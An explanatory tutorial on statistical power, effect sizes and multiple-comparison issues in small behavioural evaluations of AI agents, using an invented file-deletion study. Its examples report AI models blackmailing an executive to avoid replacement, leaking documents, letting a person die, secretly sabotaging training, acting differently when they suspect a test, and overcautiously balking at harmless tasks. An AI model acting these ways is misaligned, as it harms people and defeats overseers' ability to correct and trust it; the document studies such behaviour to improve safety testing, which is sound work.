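# Statistical power, effect sizes and Holm–Bonferroni correction in small behavioural evaluations of language models

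## What is a small behavioural evaluation, and what is statistical power?

A behavioural evaluation tests what a language model does rather than what it knows. Researchers place the model in a situation, often as an agent (a model that can run commands and operate other software), and record whether it takes an action of interest, such as deleting a file without permission. Each run of the model is a trial and yields one outcome. An evaluation is small when it has only tens of trials per condition, where a condition is a fixed set-up, such as the model with or without a safety instruction.

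Statistical power is the probability that a study gives a significant result when a real difference of a stated size exists. Small evaluations often have low power. When one finds no significant effect from a safeguard, a reader who does not know the study's power cannot tell whether the safeguard failed or the study was too small to detect its effect.

### An invented study

The running example is an invented study in which a language-model agent manages a firm's file server. The disk fills up, a message asks the agent to free some space, and the quickest remedy is to delete a large folder that holds the only backup of the firm's accounts. Each trial is recorded as unsafe if the agent deletes anything in that folder without asking, and as safe otherwise. A grader also gives every trial a severity score from 0 (no harm) to 100 (complete and irreversible loss), so that deleting one old spreadsheet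 scores lower than deleting the whole folder.

The control is the agent as it stands. Each of the five interventions changes one thing:

- instruction: a line in the agent's standing orders forbids permanent deletion without approval;
- reminder: the same rule appears again before every command;
- plan: the agent must write down what it intends to do before it acts;
- monitor: a second model reads each command and can block it;
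- training: the developers train the model further on examples in which an agent asks first.

With 50 trials in each of the six conditions, the study has 300 trials.

### Why trials are few

Asking a chatbot three hundred short questions costs almost nothing, but long agent runs are expensive. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on a replay of world events, puts the cost of one simulation at about $50 with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. At those prices, the invented study's 300 runs would cost between $15,000 and $45,000. In *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep to a requested running time, 666 runs of one agent cost between $3,000 and $12,000 at list prices, or roughly $4.50 to $18 each. The whole project still cost about $93,000, even though each agent ran each task only once per requested duration. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and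 colleagues (2026) name insufficient statistical power as one of four pressures on agent evaluation, because evaluators can afford few repetitions.

Evaluations take labour as well as money, because somebody has to build the scenario, the task or situation that the model meets. A believable scenario needs both a safe and an unsafe way to complete it. *PropensityBench* (2025) describes two separate hurdles, expert knowledge of the risk and the technical work of turning a story into tools that behave consistently. It rules out crowdsourcing as impractical, and instead automates the writing and has people review the whole benchmark.

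Grading also takes human work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for models that sabotage safety research and used another language model to flag suspicious runs. When people read a subset of the flagged runs, every one was a false alarm, so the team relied on manual reading for its sabotage results. Automatic grading can be more accurate when the outcome is plainer. For *SayDo*, a benchmark of unsafe actions by models that control a robot, Alt (2026) checked 50 answers by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 48.

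*SayDo* also shows that a large study can consist of small cells. It has 11,480 runs, but it tests each model on each task only ten times per condition and setting, so any claim about one model on one task rests on ten trials in each cell.

### Why the same prompt gives different behaviour

An evaluation needs more than one trial per condition because a model does not always do the same thing. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain why in *The Token Not Taken*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software draws one. The program around the model turns the finished text into an action, carries it out and feeds the result back for the model to continue from. A single different token can therefore lead to a different command, and the output of that command affects everything that follows. On the firm's server, one run might list the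 folder's contents first and come across the word "backup", while another goes straight to deletion.

A language model's scores can vary between identical runs even at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory remove chance. Temperature controls how freely the model departs from the most likely token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times over the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and settings, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. These tasks had no safety content, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to coding.

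The servers are part of the explanation. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the lower temperature is itself being studied, because it changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the remaining variance. An agent that deletes the backup in 40% of runs at its normal temperature might ask permission in nearly every run at temperature zero, and the evaluation would miss the risk the firm faces in practice.

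### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose 20 of the 50 control trials (40%) end in an unsafe action, compared with 8 of the 50 trials with the instruction (16%). Another 50 control trials might easily produce 17 or 24 unsafe actions, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the value that unlimited trials would give. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the square root of rate × (1 − rate) ÷ trials. The control's standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) = 0.0693, or about 7 percentage points, and the instruction's is 0.0518. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, √(0.0693² + 0.0518²) = 0.0865, or a little under 9 percentage points.

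A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Here it runs from 7 to 41 points around the observed drop of 24. Intervals built this way contain the true difference in about 95% of studies, or somewhat fewer when counts are very small. The instruction may do almost nothing or may remove most of the problem, and 50 trials per condition are too few to tell which.

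The null hypothesis is that there is no difference, here that the agent deletes files equally often with and without the instruction. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For 20 against 8, the p-value is about 0.01, depending on the test used, so if the instruction had no effect, about one study in a hundred would show a gap at least this large.

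A p-value of 0.01 is calculated by assuming that the instruction does nothing, so it doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that the instruction does nothing. Working out that chance also requires knowing how often such safeguards work. If 10 out of 100 candidate safeguards work, a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 60% power will on average give significant results for 6 of the working ones and 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so more than 40% of the significant results will be false. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect, since a trivial difference gives a tiny p-value if there are enough trials.

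Alpha is the false-positive rate that researchers agree to tolerate when there is no difference, usually 0.05. They call a result significant when its p-value is at or below alpha, so the instruction's 0.01 qualifies. (Five interventions give five chances of a false positive, which is why researchers correct for multiple comparisons.)

A false positive is a significant result where no difference exists. For example, the reminder might change nothing, but its 50 trials happen to go well and the test gives p = 0.03. A false negative is a non-significant result where a difference does exist, as when the plan halves the unsafe rate from 40% to 20% but the test gives p = 0.15 and the team drops it. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative. With 50 trials per condition and alpha at 0.05, the power to detect that halving is only about 60%, so about four in ten such studies would miss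 it.

A two-sided test counts gaps in either direction as evidence against the null hypothesis. A one-sided test counts only the direction that the researchers named in advance, such as fewer deletions, and for the instruction it would halve the p-value to about 0.005. A one-sided test also needs fewer trials. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) justifies 50 trials per condition as enough for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.5 on a standard scale for gaps between two rates. That is correct for a one-sided test, but a two-sided test needs about 63.

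Safety interventions can backfire, and detecting this requires a two-sided test rather than a one-sided test for improvement. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports a preregistered test (one whose hypotheses were recorded before the data were collected) of an added instruction meant to lower an index of harmful behaviour in groups of agents. In one Japanese-language comparison, the index was about a third of a standard deviation higher with the instruction, with an interval from −0.41 to +1.16. This result is compatible with serious harm, no effect or a modest benefit.

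### What power depends on

The power of a given test depends on the number of trials, the size of the true effect, the noise and alpha. Noise here means the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores among trials in the same condition. The table is for a two-sided test comparing average severity between the control and one intervention, using the normal (bell-curve) approximation.

| Change from the first row | Trials per condition | True difference in severity | Standard deviation | Alpha | Power |
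|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 points | 20 points | 0.05 | 71% |
| Twice the trials | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Half the effect | 50 | 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 24% |
| More noise | 50 | 10 | 30 | 0.05 | 38% |
| Stricter alpha | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.01 | 47% |
| Half the effect, four times the trials | 200 | 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 71% |

In the first row, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2 ÷ 50) = 4 points, so the true effect is 2.5 standard errors. The test detects an effect when the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors, which happens in about seven studies in ten. If the true effect were half as large, it would be only 1.25 standard errors. Bringing it back to 2.5 would require four times as many trials, because the standard error would have to halve and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.

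Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give a simpler example of how power depends on sample size. If 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another, a survey of 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 will find one only about 30% of the time. They add that a significant result does not prove that a study had high power, and they advise against calculating power after a study from the observed effect.

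In recent agent studies, the number of runs needed varies widely with the comparison being made. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, estimates that detecting a particular model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each agent, while distinguishing similar agents on the same model takes roughly 39 to 113. Alpha can also be the main factor in how many runs are needed. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between agents, divides alpha by 216 for its most detailed comparisons. At that threshold, with 40 runs per cell, only effects of at least 40 percentage points can reach 80% power, so the study bases its inferences on pooled estimates.

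### What each error costs

In safety work, a false positive leads to the adoption of a safeguard that doesn't work. If the firm adopts the reminder because of a lucky result in 50 trials, it pays a little for longer prompts. The greater harm comes from believing that its backup is now safe, because the firm may then give the agent wider access or decide it doesn't need the monitor.

A false negative usually means discarding something that works. When the outcome under test is a side effect, it can mean overlooking a real problem, because "no significant difference" looks like good news. For example, the instruction might stop the agent from clearing harmless temporary files as well as the backup. This kind of overcaution is common enough to test for. Alt also ran a harmless version of every robot task, and the safest models showed signs of balking at those. Small samples make such overcaution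 hard to detect. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) tests ProvenanceGuard, a system that intervenes when an agent strays from its user's request, and finds no significant rise in unnecessary interventions. But the labelled data included only 34 cases in which the agent was behaving properly, and the authors warn that the null result may reflect too little evidence.

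Researchers conventionally set alpha at 0.05 and power at 80%, which accepts a false-negative risk four times the false-positive risk. A safety team has no particular reason to want that ratio. A looser alpha may be sensible when testing a simple instruction that the firm can quickly withdraw, because a false positive does little damage. When testing whether an intervention does harm, a 20% chance of missing the harm seems high.

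### Pilots and confirmatory studies

A pilot is a small preliminary run that tests whether the procedure works and how noisy the outcomes are. A confirmatory study tests a hypothesis, and the researchers fix the hypothesis, the number of trials and the analysis beforehand. In the file server example, ten pilot trials per condition could show, without a p-value, that the agent never finds the backup folder or that two graders disagree widely about severity.

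Faults of this kind are common. In early versions of *SayDo*, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt placed one or two innocuous tasks before each hazardous one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, lists frequent technical failures and wrong tool use among its limitations because they made the agents' safety behaviour hard to judge. A pilot can reveal such faults with less effort than a full evaluation.

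A pilot is also used to estimate noise, which researchers need to know when planning the main study. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) shows the procedure. For each candidate sample size, the researchers simulated 1,000 datasets, with random variation set to the pilot's estimates, and counted how often the planned test gave a significant result. For an effect as large as the pilot's, one version of the simulation gave 93% power at 456 attacks and 97% at 608. They set a target of 650 and collected slightly more to allow for exclusions. Their final analyses used an alpha of 0.01, stricter than the 0.05 used in the simulations, so their actual power was somewhat lower than those figures.

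## How large an effect should the evaluation be able to detect?

A power calculation starts from an effect size, a measure of how much two conditions differ. Researchers must choose a scale for it and then decide the smallest value on that scale they need to detect. The scale matters because the same result can look large on one scale and small on another.

### Scales for yes-or-no outcomes

In the invented study, 40% of control trials and 16% of trials with the instruction ended in an unsafe action. The risk difference is one rate minus the other, here 24 percentage points. It directly gives the change in incidents, which is 24 fewer deletions for every 100 times the disk fills up.

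The risk ratio is the unsafe rate with the instruction divided by the rate without it. Here it is 16% ÷ 40% = 0.40, so the instruction reduces unsafe actions by 60%. The ratio depends on whether the researchers count unsafe or safe runs. In the same data, safe runs rise from 60% to 84%, a ratio of 1.4.

The odds ratio avoids that problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of an unsafe action are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67 in the control and 0.16 ÷ 0.84 = 0.19 with the instruction, which gives an odds ratio of 0.29. Counting safe runs instead inverts the ratio to 3.5 without changing its meaning. However, readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. The two nearly agree when a behaviour is rare, but the odds ratio makes the effect look much larger when the behaviour is common.

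Cohen's h, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is less intuitive but more useful for planning. For two rates p₁ and p₂, with angles in radians,

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂).

For the instruction, h = 1.369 − 0.823 = 0.55. The noise in an observed rate is greatest near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The arcsine in the formula compensates by stretching the two ends of the scale until the noise is about equal everywhere. With n trials per condition, the standard error of h is roughly √(2 ÷ n) whatever the rates, so two effects with the same h are about equally hard to detect. This approximation fails when counts are very small. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* used h to justify its number of trials.

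Suppose one safeguard halves an unsafe rate from 50% to 25%, and another halves a rate from 10% to 5%. Both have a risk ratio of 0.50, but their values of h are very different:

- 50% to 25%: h = 1.5708 − 1.0472 = 0.52
- 10% to 5%: h = 0.6435 − 0.4510 = 0.19

The number of trials needed is proportional to 1 ÷ h², so the rarer behaviour requires about seven times as many. Its gap is a fifth as large (5 points against 25), but the standard error of the difference is more than half as large.

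### A published result on every scale

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested a safety instruction much like the one in the invented study. Claude Opus 4 played an email agent at a fictional company, with the goal of serving American interests. It learned from the company's emails that a system with opposing goals would replace it that day, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers then added three lines to its instructions: not to jeopardise human safety, not to spread personal affairs or use them as leverage, and not to disclose confidential information to outsiders. The blackmail rate fell to 37%. In a second scenario, where the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor, the same lines lowered the leak rate from 96% to 75%.

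| Change in unsafe rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented halving, 50% to 25% | 25 points | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Invented halving, 10% to 5% | 5 points | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Invented instruction, 40% to 16% | 24 points | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, blackmail, 96% to 37% | 59 points | 0.39 | 0.024 | 1.43 |
| Anthropic, espionage, 96% to 75% | 21 points | 0.78 | 0.125 | 0.64 |

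The blackmail result is large on every scale. A 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 49 to 69 percentage points, so 100 runs per condition were ample for an effect of this size. The odds ratio is much less certain because it depends on just four baseline runs without blackmail. The odds of blackmail fell by a factor of about 41, with an interval from 14 to 120.

The espionage result is harder to judge. The instruction cut the odds of a leak to an eighth but prevented only about one leak in five. An operator worried about leaks should look at the risk difference and the 75% leak rate that remained. Anthropic likewise concluded that simple instructions help but do not reliably stop the behaviour.

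### Scales for graded scores

For the severity score, the simplest measure of effect size is the difference in average scores between conditions, say 10 points out of 100. Cohen's d divides this difference by the standard deviation within conditions, so with a standard deviation of 20 points, d = 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. If the scores were noisier, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the same difference would give d = 0.33.

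The probability of superiority is the chance that a random trial from one condition scores higher than a random trial from the other, with ties counting half. Suppose three control trials score 80, 60 and 10, and three trials with the instruction score 60, 10 and 0. The control score is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, equal in two and lower in one, so the probability of superiority is (6 + 1) ÷ 9 = 0.78. A value of 0.5 means that neither condition tends to score higher. The Mann–Whitney test is based on this count of pairs.

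Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the control scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower, which here is (6 − 1) ÷ 9 = 0.56. It equals twice the probability of superiority, minus 1.

If scores in both conditions follow bell curves with the same spread, the probability of superiority is Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The √2 appears because the difference between two independently drawn scores has √2 times the spread of either score alone. A d of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of superiority of 0.71 and a Cliff's delta of 0.43. A d of 0.5 corresponds to 0.64 and 0.28, respectively.

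Severity scores in an agent evaluation may be far from normally distributed. Suppose every safe trial scores 0 and every unsafe trial scores 80, with unsafe rates of 40% and 16%. Then d is 0.55, and the formula gives a probability of superiority of 0.65, while counting pairs gives 0.62. Cliff's delta is 0.24, exactly the risk difference, because with only two possible scores the severity scale adds no information beyond whether each trial was unsafe.

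Two interventions can also rank differently on average severity and on probability of superiority. If the monitor prevents only the two worst losses in 50 trials, the average severity falls by up to 4 points but the probability of superiority barely changes. If the reminder lowers every score by one point, the average falls by only 1 point but the probability of superiority can change much more. A firm that cares about total losses should plan around the average.

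### The smallest effect worth detecting

Lakens argues in *Sample Size Justification* that the strongest reason for a sample size is an explicit statement of the smallest effect that would matter. Nobody knows the true effect before the study, so a team that plans for the effect it expects will have too little power if that estimate is too high. A pilot's result is usually too imprecise to fix this. If the team instead plans for the smallest effect that would matter, it knows its risk of missing any effect at least that large.

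The evaluation should be able to detect the smallest effect that would change the decision at stake. Suppose the monitor costs the firm $6,000 a year, the disk fills up 40 times a year and each unsafe deletion costs $2,000 to repair. The monitor pays for itself if it prevents three deletions in 40, a risk difference of 7.5 points. We use the risk difference because the firm pays per deletion. The target also helps the firm interpret a disappointing result. If the confidence interval rules out a drop of 7.5 points or more, the firm can save the $6,000.

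The instruction takes almost no effort to include, so nearly any reduction in deletions would justify keeping it. Whether to let the agent work unsupervised depends instead on the deletion rate that remains. If the firm will accept a rate of at most 1%, a fall from 40% to 16% is far from enough, even if it is statistically significant.

The next step is to compare the smallest effect of interest with the smallest effect the study can detect within its budget. With 50 trials per condition, the standard error of h is √(2 ÷ 50) = 0.2. A two-sided test at the usual alpha of 0.05 has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, so the minimum detectable effect is h = 0.56. From a control rate of 40%, that means a fall to about 15%. The rate must fall to about 12% for 90% power and about 10% for 95% power. Detecting the firm's 7.5-point target with 80% power would take roughly 640 trials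 per condition. The firm therefore cannot use the study as designed to decide whether the monitor is worth buying, unless the monitor lowers the rate by far more than 7.5 points.

Lakens also recommends calculating the smallest observed effect that would reach significance. With 50 trials per condition, this is about d = 0.4, or 8 points of severity when the standard deviation is 20. If the true benefit is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it. When researchers cannot run more trials, Lakens advises them to focus on the estimated effect and its confidence interval rather than p-values.

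Choosing a smallest effect of interest involves judgement, and two firms may reasonably choose different values. Most researchers still seem able to do it. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials for choosing a value, and most of them set one.

### "Small", "medium" and "large"

Many researchers skip this judgement and use Cohen's labels instead, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large for both d and h. A team might then say it planned its study to detect a medium effect.

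The objection is that the labels have no connection with any decision. Halving a 10% deletion rate has an h of 0.19, which counts as small, though it would prevent half of the firm's losses. A fall from 50% to 25% and a fall from 6.7% to zero both have an h of 0.52, which counts as medium, but after the first the agent still misbehaves in a quarter of its runs.

Labels such as "small" and "medium" are easiest to defend when the units mean little. A ten-point difference on a grader's own severity scale is hard to interpret, and d at least relates it to the usual spread of scores. But inconsistent grading widens that spread, so it can turn a "medium" effect into a "small" one. It would be better to describe what ten points means, for instance the difference between losing one month of accounts and losing two.

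The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the labels to judge importance, but h and d themselves remain convenient for calculating how many trials are needed. Cohen advised readers to prefer values from theory or experience in their own field. Lakens criticises rules of thumb that assume a typical effect is medium, and points out that Cohen expected many effects in personality, social and clinical psychology to be small. One such rule began as advice to collect more than 50 observations per condition unless the effects are large, but careless citation turned it into a justification for stopping at 50.

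### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when the control's rate is so low that an intervention has little room to improve it. If the agent deletes the backup in 2% of control trials, 50 trials will contain one deletion on average, and even a perfect safeguard can lower the rate by only 2 points. If there were no deletions in 50 trials with the safeguard, the control would need six in its 50 trials for an exact test to give p < 0.05 (five give p = 0.056 and six give p = 0.027). A control with a true rate of 2% will almost never produce six or more.

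Many models now score at or near zero on Anthropic's blackmail scenario. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, extended the experiment to 22 models with 100 runs per condition. A safety instruction lowered the blackmail rate from 91% to 9% for GPT-4.1, but only from 99% to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, among others, had rates of 0% or 1% under every set of instructions, including one that permitted any strategy, so the scenario cannot be used to test whether the safety instruction works on those models. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the evaluation.

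A ceiling effect is the reverse of a floor effect, and it mainly hides harm. In the same forum post, permissive instructions raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of leaking documents from 54% to 100%. In a scenario where the model could let an executive die, it already did so 91% of the time without those instructions, and the rate did not rise with them. The permissive wording may be harmless in that scenario, or the rate may have had too little room to rise.

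A harder scenario can raise a baseline rate that is too close to zero to show a reduction. On the firm's server, the message could add that everyone who might approve a deletion is on a plane and that payroll will fail in ten minutes. Anthropic did much the same. Its researchers repeatedly revised their prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models. They also closed off the alternatives by stating that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. When the scenario included neither a threat to the model nor a conflict of goals, every model's rate of harmful behaviour was zero, except for one model that leaked once in 100 runs, so a test of the safety instruction in that version would have found no effect.

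Scenarios designed to provoke blackmail are less realistic, so a 96% blackmail rate in one of them is not an estimate of how often the model blackmails people in real deployments. Anthropic acknowledged that real deployments offer more alternatives, and that placing so many important facts side by side may have prompted the model to use them. The effect of a safeguard may not carry over either, since an instruction that fails under extreme pressure might be adequate in ordinary use.

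Pressure can also make a scenario look like a test. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. A control rate may therefore be low because the model recognises the test rather than because it is safe.

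Tuning a scenario also distorts comparisons between models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 trials, while most other models never did. They had developed the scenario largely by testing it on that model and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that the other models' low rates may only mean that they had not found the right version for those models. Comparing the same model with and without a safeguard avoids this problem. A moderately harder scenario is often worth using for that comparison, provided that the team reports the result as performance under pressure. To estimate how often harm will occur in ordinary use, the team has to keep the realistic scenario and run more trials.

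### How grading errors shrink an effect

So far, the calculations have assumed that every trial has the correct label. A grader's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a trial that really was unsafe, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a trial that really was safe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate the grader reports:

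reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

The last term is the same for both conditions if the grader is equally accurate on both, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the multiplier is 0.8. The control's true rate of 40% becomes 42%, the instruction's 16% becomes 22.8%, and the 24-point gap shrinks to 19.2 points. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises by about 56% (1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56) if the variance stays the same.

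In practice the variance usually rises too, because grading errors pull low rates towards 50%. In this example the full increase is about 75%. For a fall from 10% to 5%, the reported rates are 18% and 14%, and the study needs about three times as many trials as it would with a perfect grader. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms cause most of the loss of power. They can also hide the fact that the control's true rate is already near zero. A control with a true rate of 2% would appear to misbehave in 11.6% of trials, but nearly all of these would be false alarms that no safeguard could remove.

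False alarms also distort the risk ratio. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, a paper on linked records, gives an example with true rates of 10% and 5%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the measured ratio is 1.46 instead of 2. Missed cases alone would leave the ratio unchanged, because they reduce both rates in the same proportion. For severity scores, inconsistent grading adds to the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 20 points and the grader adds independent noise of 15, the total is √(20² + 15²) = 25, and a d of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

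All this assumes that the grader makes the same errors in every condition, but an intervention can easily change those errors. Suppose the plan has no effect and the true rate stays at 40%, but the agent's tidy written plans lead the grader to miss more deletions, so that its sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. The reported rate then falls from 42% to 34%, and the intervention appears to prevent 8 deletions in 100 runs when it prevents none.

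Researchers can correct for grading errors by labelling some trials by hand, estimating sensitivity and specificity, and solving the equation for the true rate. This removes the bias but does not restore the lost precision, and the estimates of the grader's accuracy add further uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 hand-labelled cases, even with unlimited trials. A single figure for agreement between a person and the automatic judge, like Alt's for *SayDo*, is not enough for the correction because it combines false positives and false negatives.

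The correction can also produce the wrong result if researchers estimate the grader's accuracy on one condition and apply it to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions and found a case where using the same correction for both reversed the result, giving high confidence that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model, and it makes sense to check it separately for each intervention too. In a study of only 300 trials, it may be simpler to have people grade them all.

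## How many trials does it take to compare two rates?

A team planning the invented study has to work out how many trials it needs to compare the unsafe rates of the control and an intervention. A short formula gives a good estimate when there are many trials. With ten or twenty per condition, it underestimates the number needed, and calculations based on exact tests are safer.

### The formula

Let p₁ be the control's true unsafe rate, p₂ the intervention's, and n the number of trials in each condition. Assume that the trials are independent. (Trials that share a scenario, or that come in matched pairs, need a different calculation.) The observed difference between the two rates is on average p₁ − p₂, with standard error

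SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n}.

As before, a two-sided test at an alpha of 0.05 needs an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, and 80% power needs a true difference of 2.80. The extra 0.84 is there because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its average. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 × SE, squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = (z for alpha/2 + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

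Here the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. For 90% power, the second z is 1.28 and the square is 10.5, so the study needs about a third more trials. A stricter alpha, such as one corrected for several comparisons, raises the first z and so also increases the number of trials needed.

For the instruction, with rates of 40% and 16%, the variance term is 0.24 + 0.1344 = 0.3744 and the squared difference is 0.0576, a ratio of 6.5. Multiplying 6.5 by 7.85 gives just over 51, which rounds up to 52 trials per condition. This is close to the 50 in the invented study.

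| Fall in unsafe rate | Trials per condition, 80% power | Trials per condition, 90% power | Unsafe actions expected in the control at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 17 | 23 | 15 |
| 50% to 25% | 55 | 74 | 28 |
| 40% to 16% | 52 | 69 | 21 |
| 20% to 10% | 197 | 263 | 39 |
| 10% to 5% | 432 | 578 | 43 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,316 | 3,100 | 46 |

Four of these rows describe a halving, and the number of trials needed ranges from 55 to 2,316. For a rare behaviour, whatever the rate, the control has to produce a little under 50 unsafe actions (last column) before a halving can be reliably detected. At 2%, it takes more than two thousand runs to collect that many. At $50 a run, comparing 2% with 1% would cost about $230,000.

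Cohen's h gives a quicker version of the same calculation, n = 15.7 ÷ h² trials per group. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, reports that detecting an h of 0.20 with 80% power takes about 393 trials per group. Its own 200 trials per group are enough to detect an h of 0.28 with the same power, which is roughly a fall from 20% to 10%. The pooled comparison, with 1,200 trials on each side, had power above 99% for the observed effect, but the comparisons within single models had only 42% to 80%.

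*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect before any runs, and cites an example from Miller in which collecting more responses lowers it from 13.2% to 7.5%.

### Fisher's exact test by hand

The formula assumes that observed rates follow a bell curve. With ten trials per condition, an observed rate can take only eleven values, and a bell curve fits their distribution poorly when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation by counting the ways the observed successes could be split between the two conditions.

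Suppose the agent deletes the backup in 4 of 10 control trials and in none of 10 trials with the monitor. If the monitor makes no difference, any four of the twenty trials were equally likely to be the unsafe ones. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four trials from twenty, 210 put all four in the control, so the probability of this split is 210 ÷ 4,845 = 0.043. A two-sided test also counts the opposite split, with all four under the monitor. This doubles the p-value to 0.087, so the result is not significant.

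With 5 unsafe trials against 0, the same count gives 252 ÷ 15,504 = 0.016, or 0.033 after doubling. So with ten trials per condition, the control needs at least five unsafe trials for the difference to be statistically significant, even if the intervention prevents every unsafe action.

A control with a true unsafe rate of 50% produces five or more unsafe actions in ten trials only 62% of the time. Almost four in ten studies of this size would therefore fail to detect an intervention that completely removes the behaviour.

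For that intervention, which lowers the rate from 50% to 0%, the formula gives only 8 trials per condition. Fisher's test has just 36% power with 8 trials and needs 12 to reach 80%. A common rule of thumb for Fisher's test is to add 2 ÷ (p₁ − p₂) trials to the formula's answer, which is 4 here. In the first row of the table, 17 trials give Fisher's test about 63% power, and adding 5 raises it to 79%. For a fall from 10% to 5%, the rule adds only 40 trials to the formula's 432.

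Adding trials does not always increase power when there are so few. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) describes an exact test comparing true rates of 40% and 90%. With 9 trials in one group and 7 in the other, the power is 61.9%. An eighth trial in the smaller group lowers it to 53.7%, because the set of possible results changes and fewer of them have p-values below the threshold. With fewer than about 20 trials per condition, calculating the power of the exact design is better than relying on a formula.

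Some published pilots are even smaller. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a benchmark of language models in Indian languages and cultural settings, ran five samples per model on each task and used Fisher's test to compare the best model with the worst. With five samples each, the test can reach p < 0.05 only if one model gets at least four more answers right than the other, so even a gap of 60 percentage points cannot be significant. *Inspect India Evals* presents these tests as descriptive and the pilot mainly as a check that the software works, and five samples cannot support stronger claims.

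### Three completions against six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10.

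The number of completions doubled, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.37, so the gap could easily be due to chance. To detect a rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power, AISI would need about 40 attempts per version by the formula, or about 46 with the allowance for Fisher's test. Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, so that would be a large undertaking.

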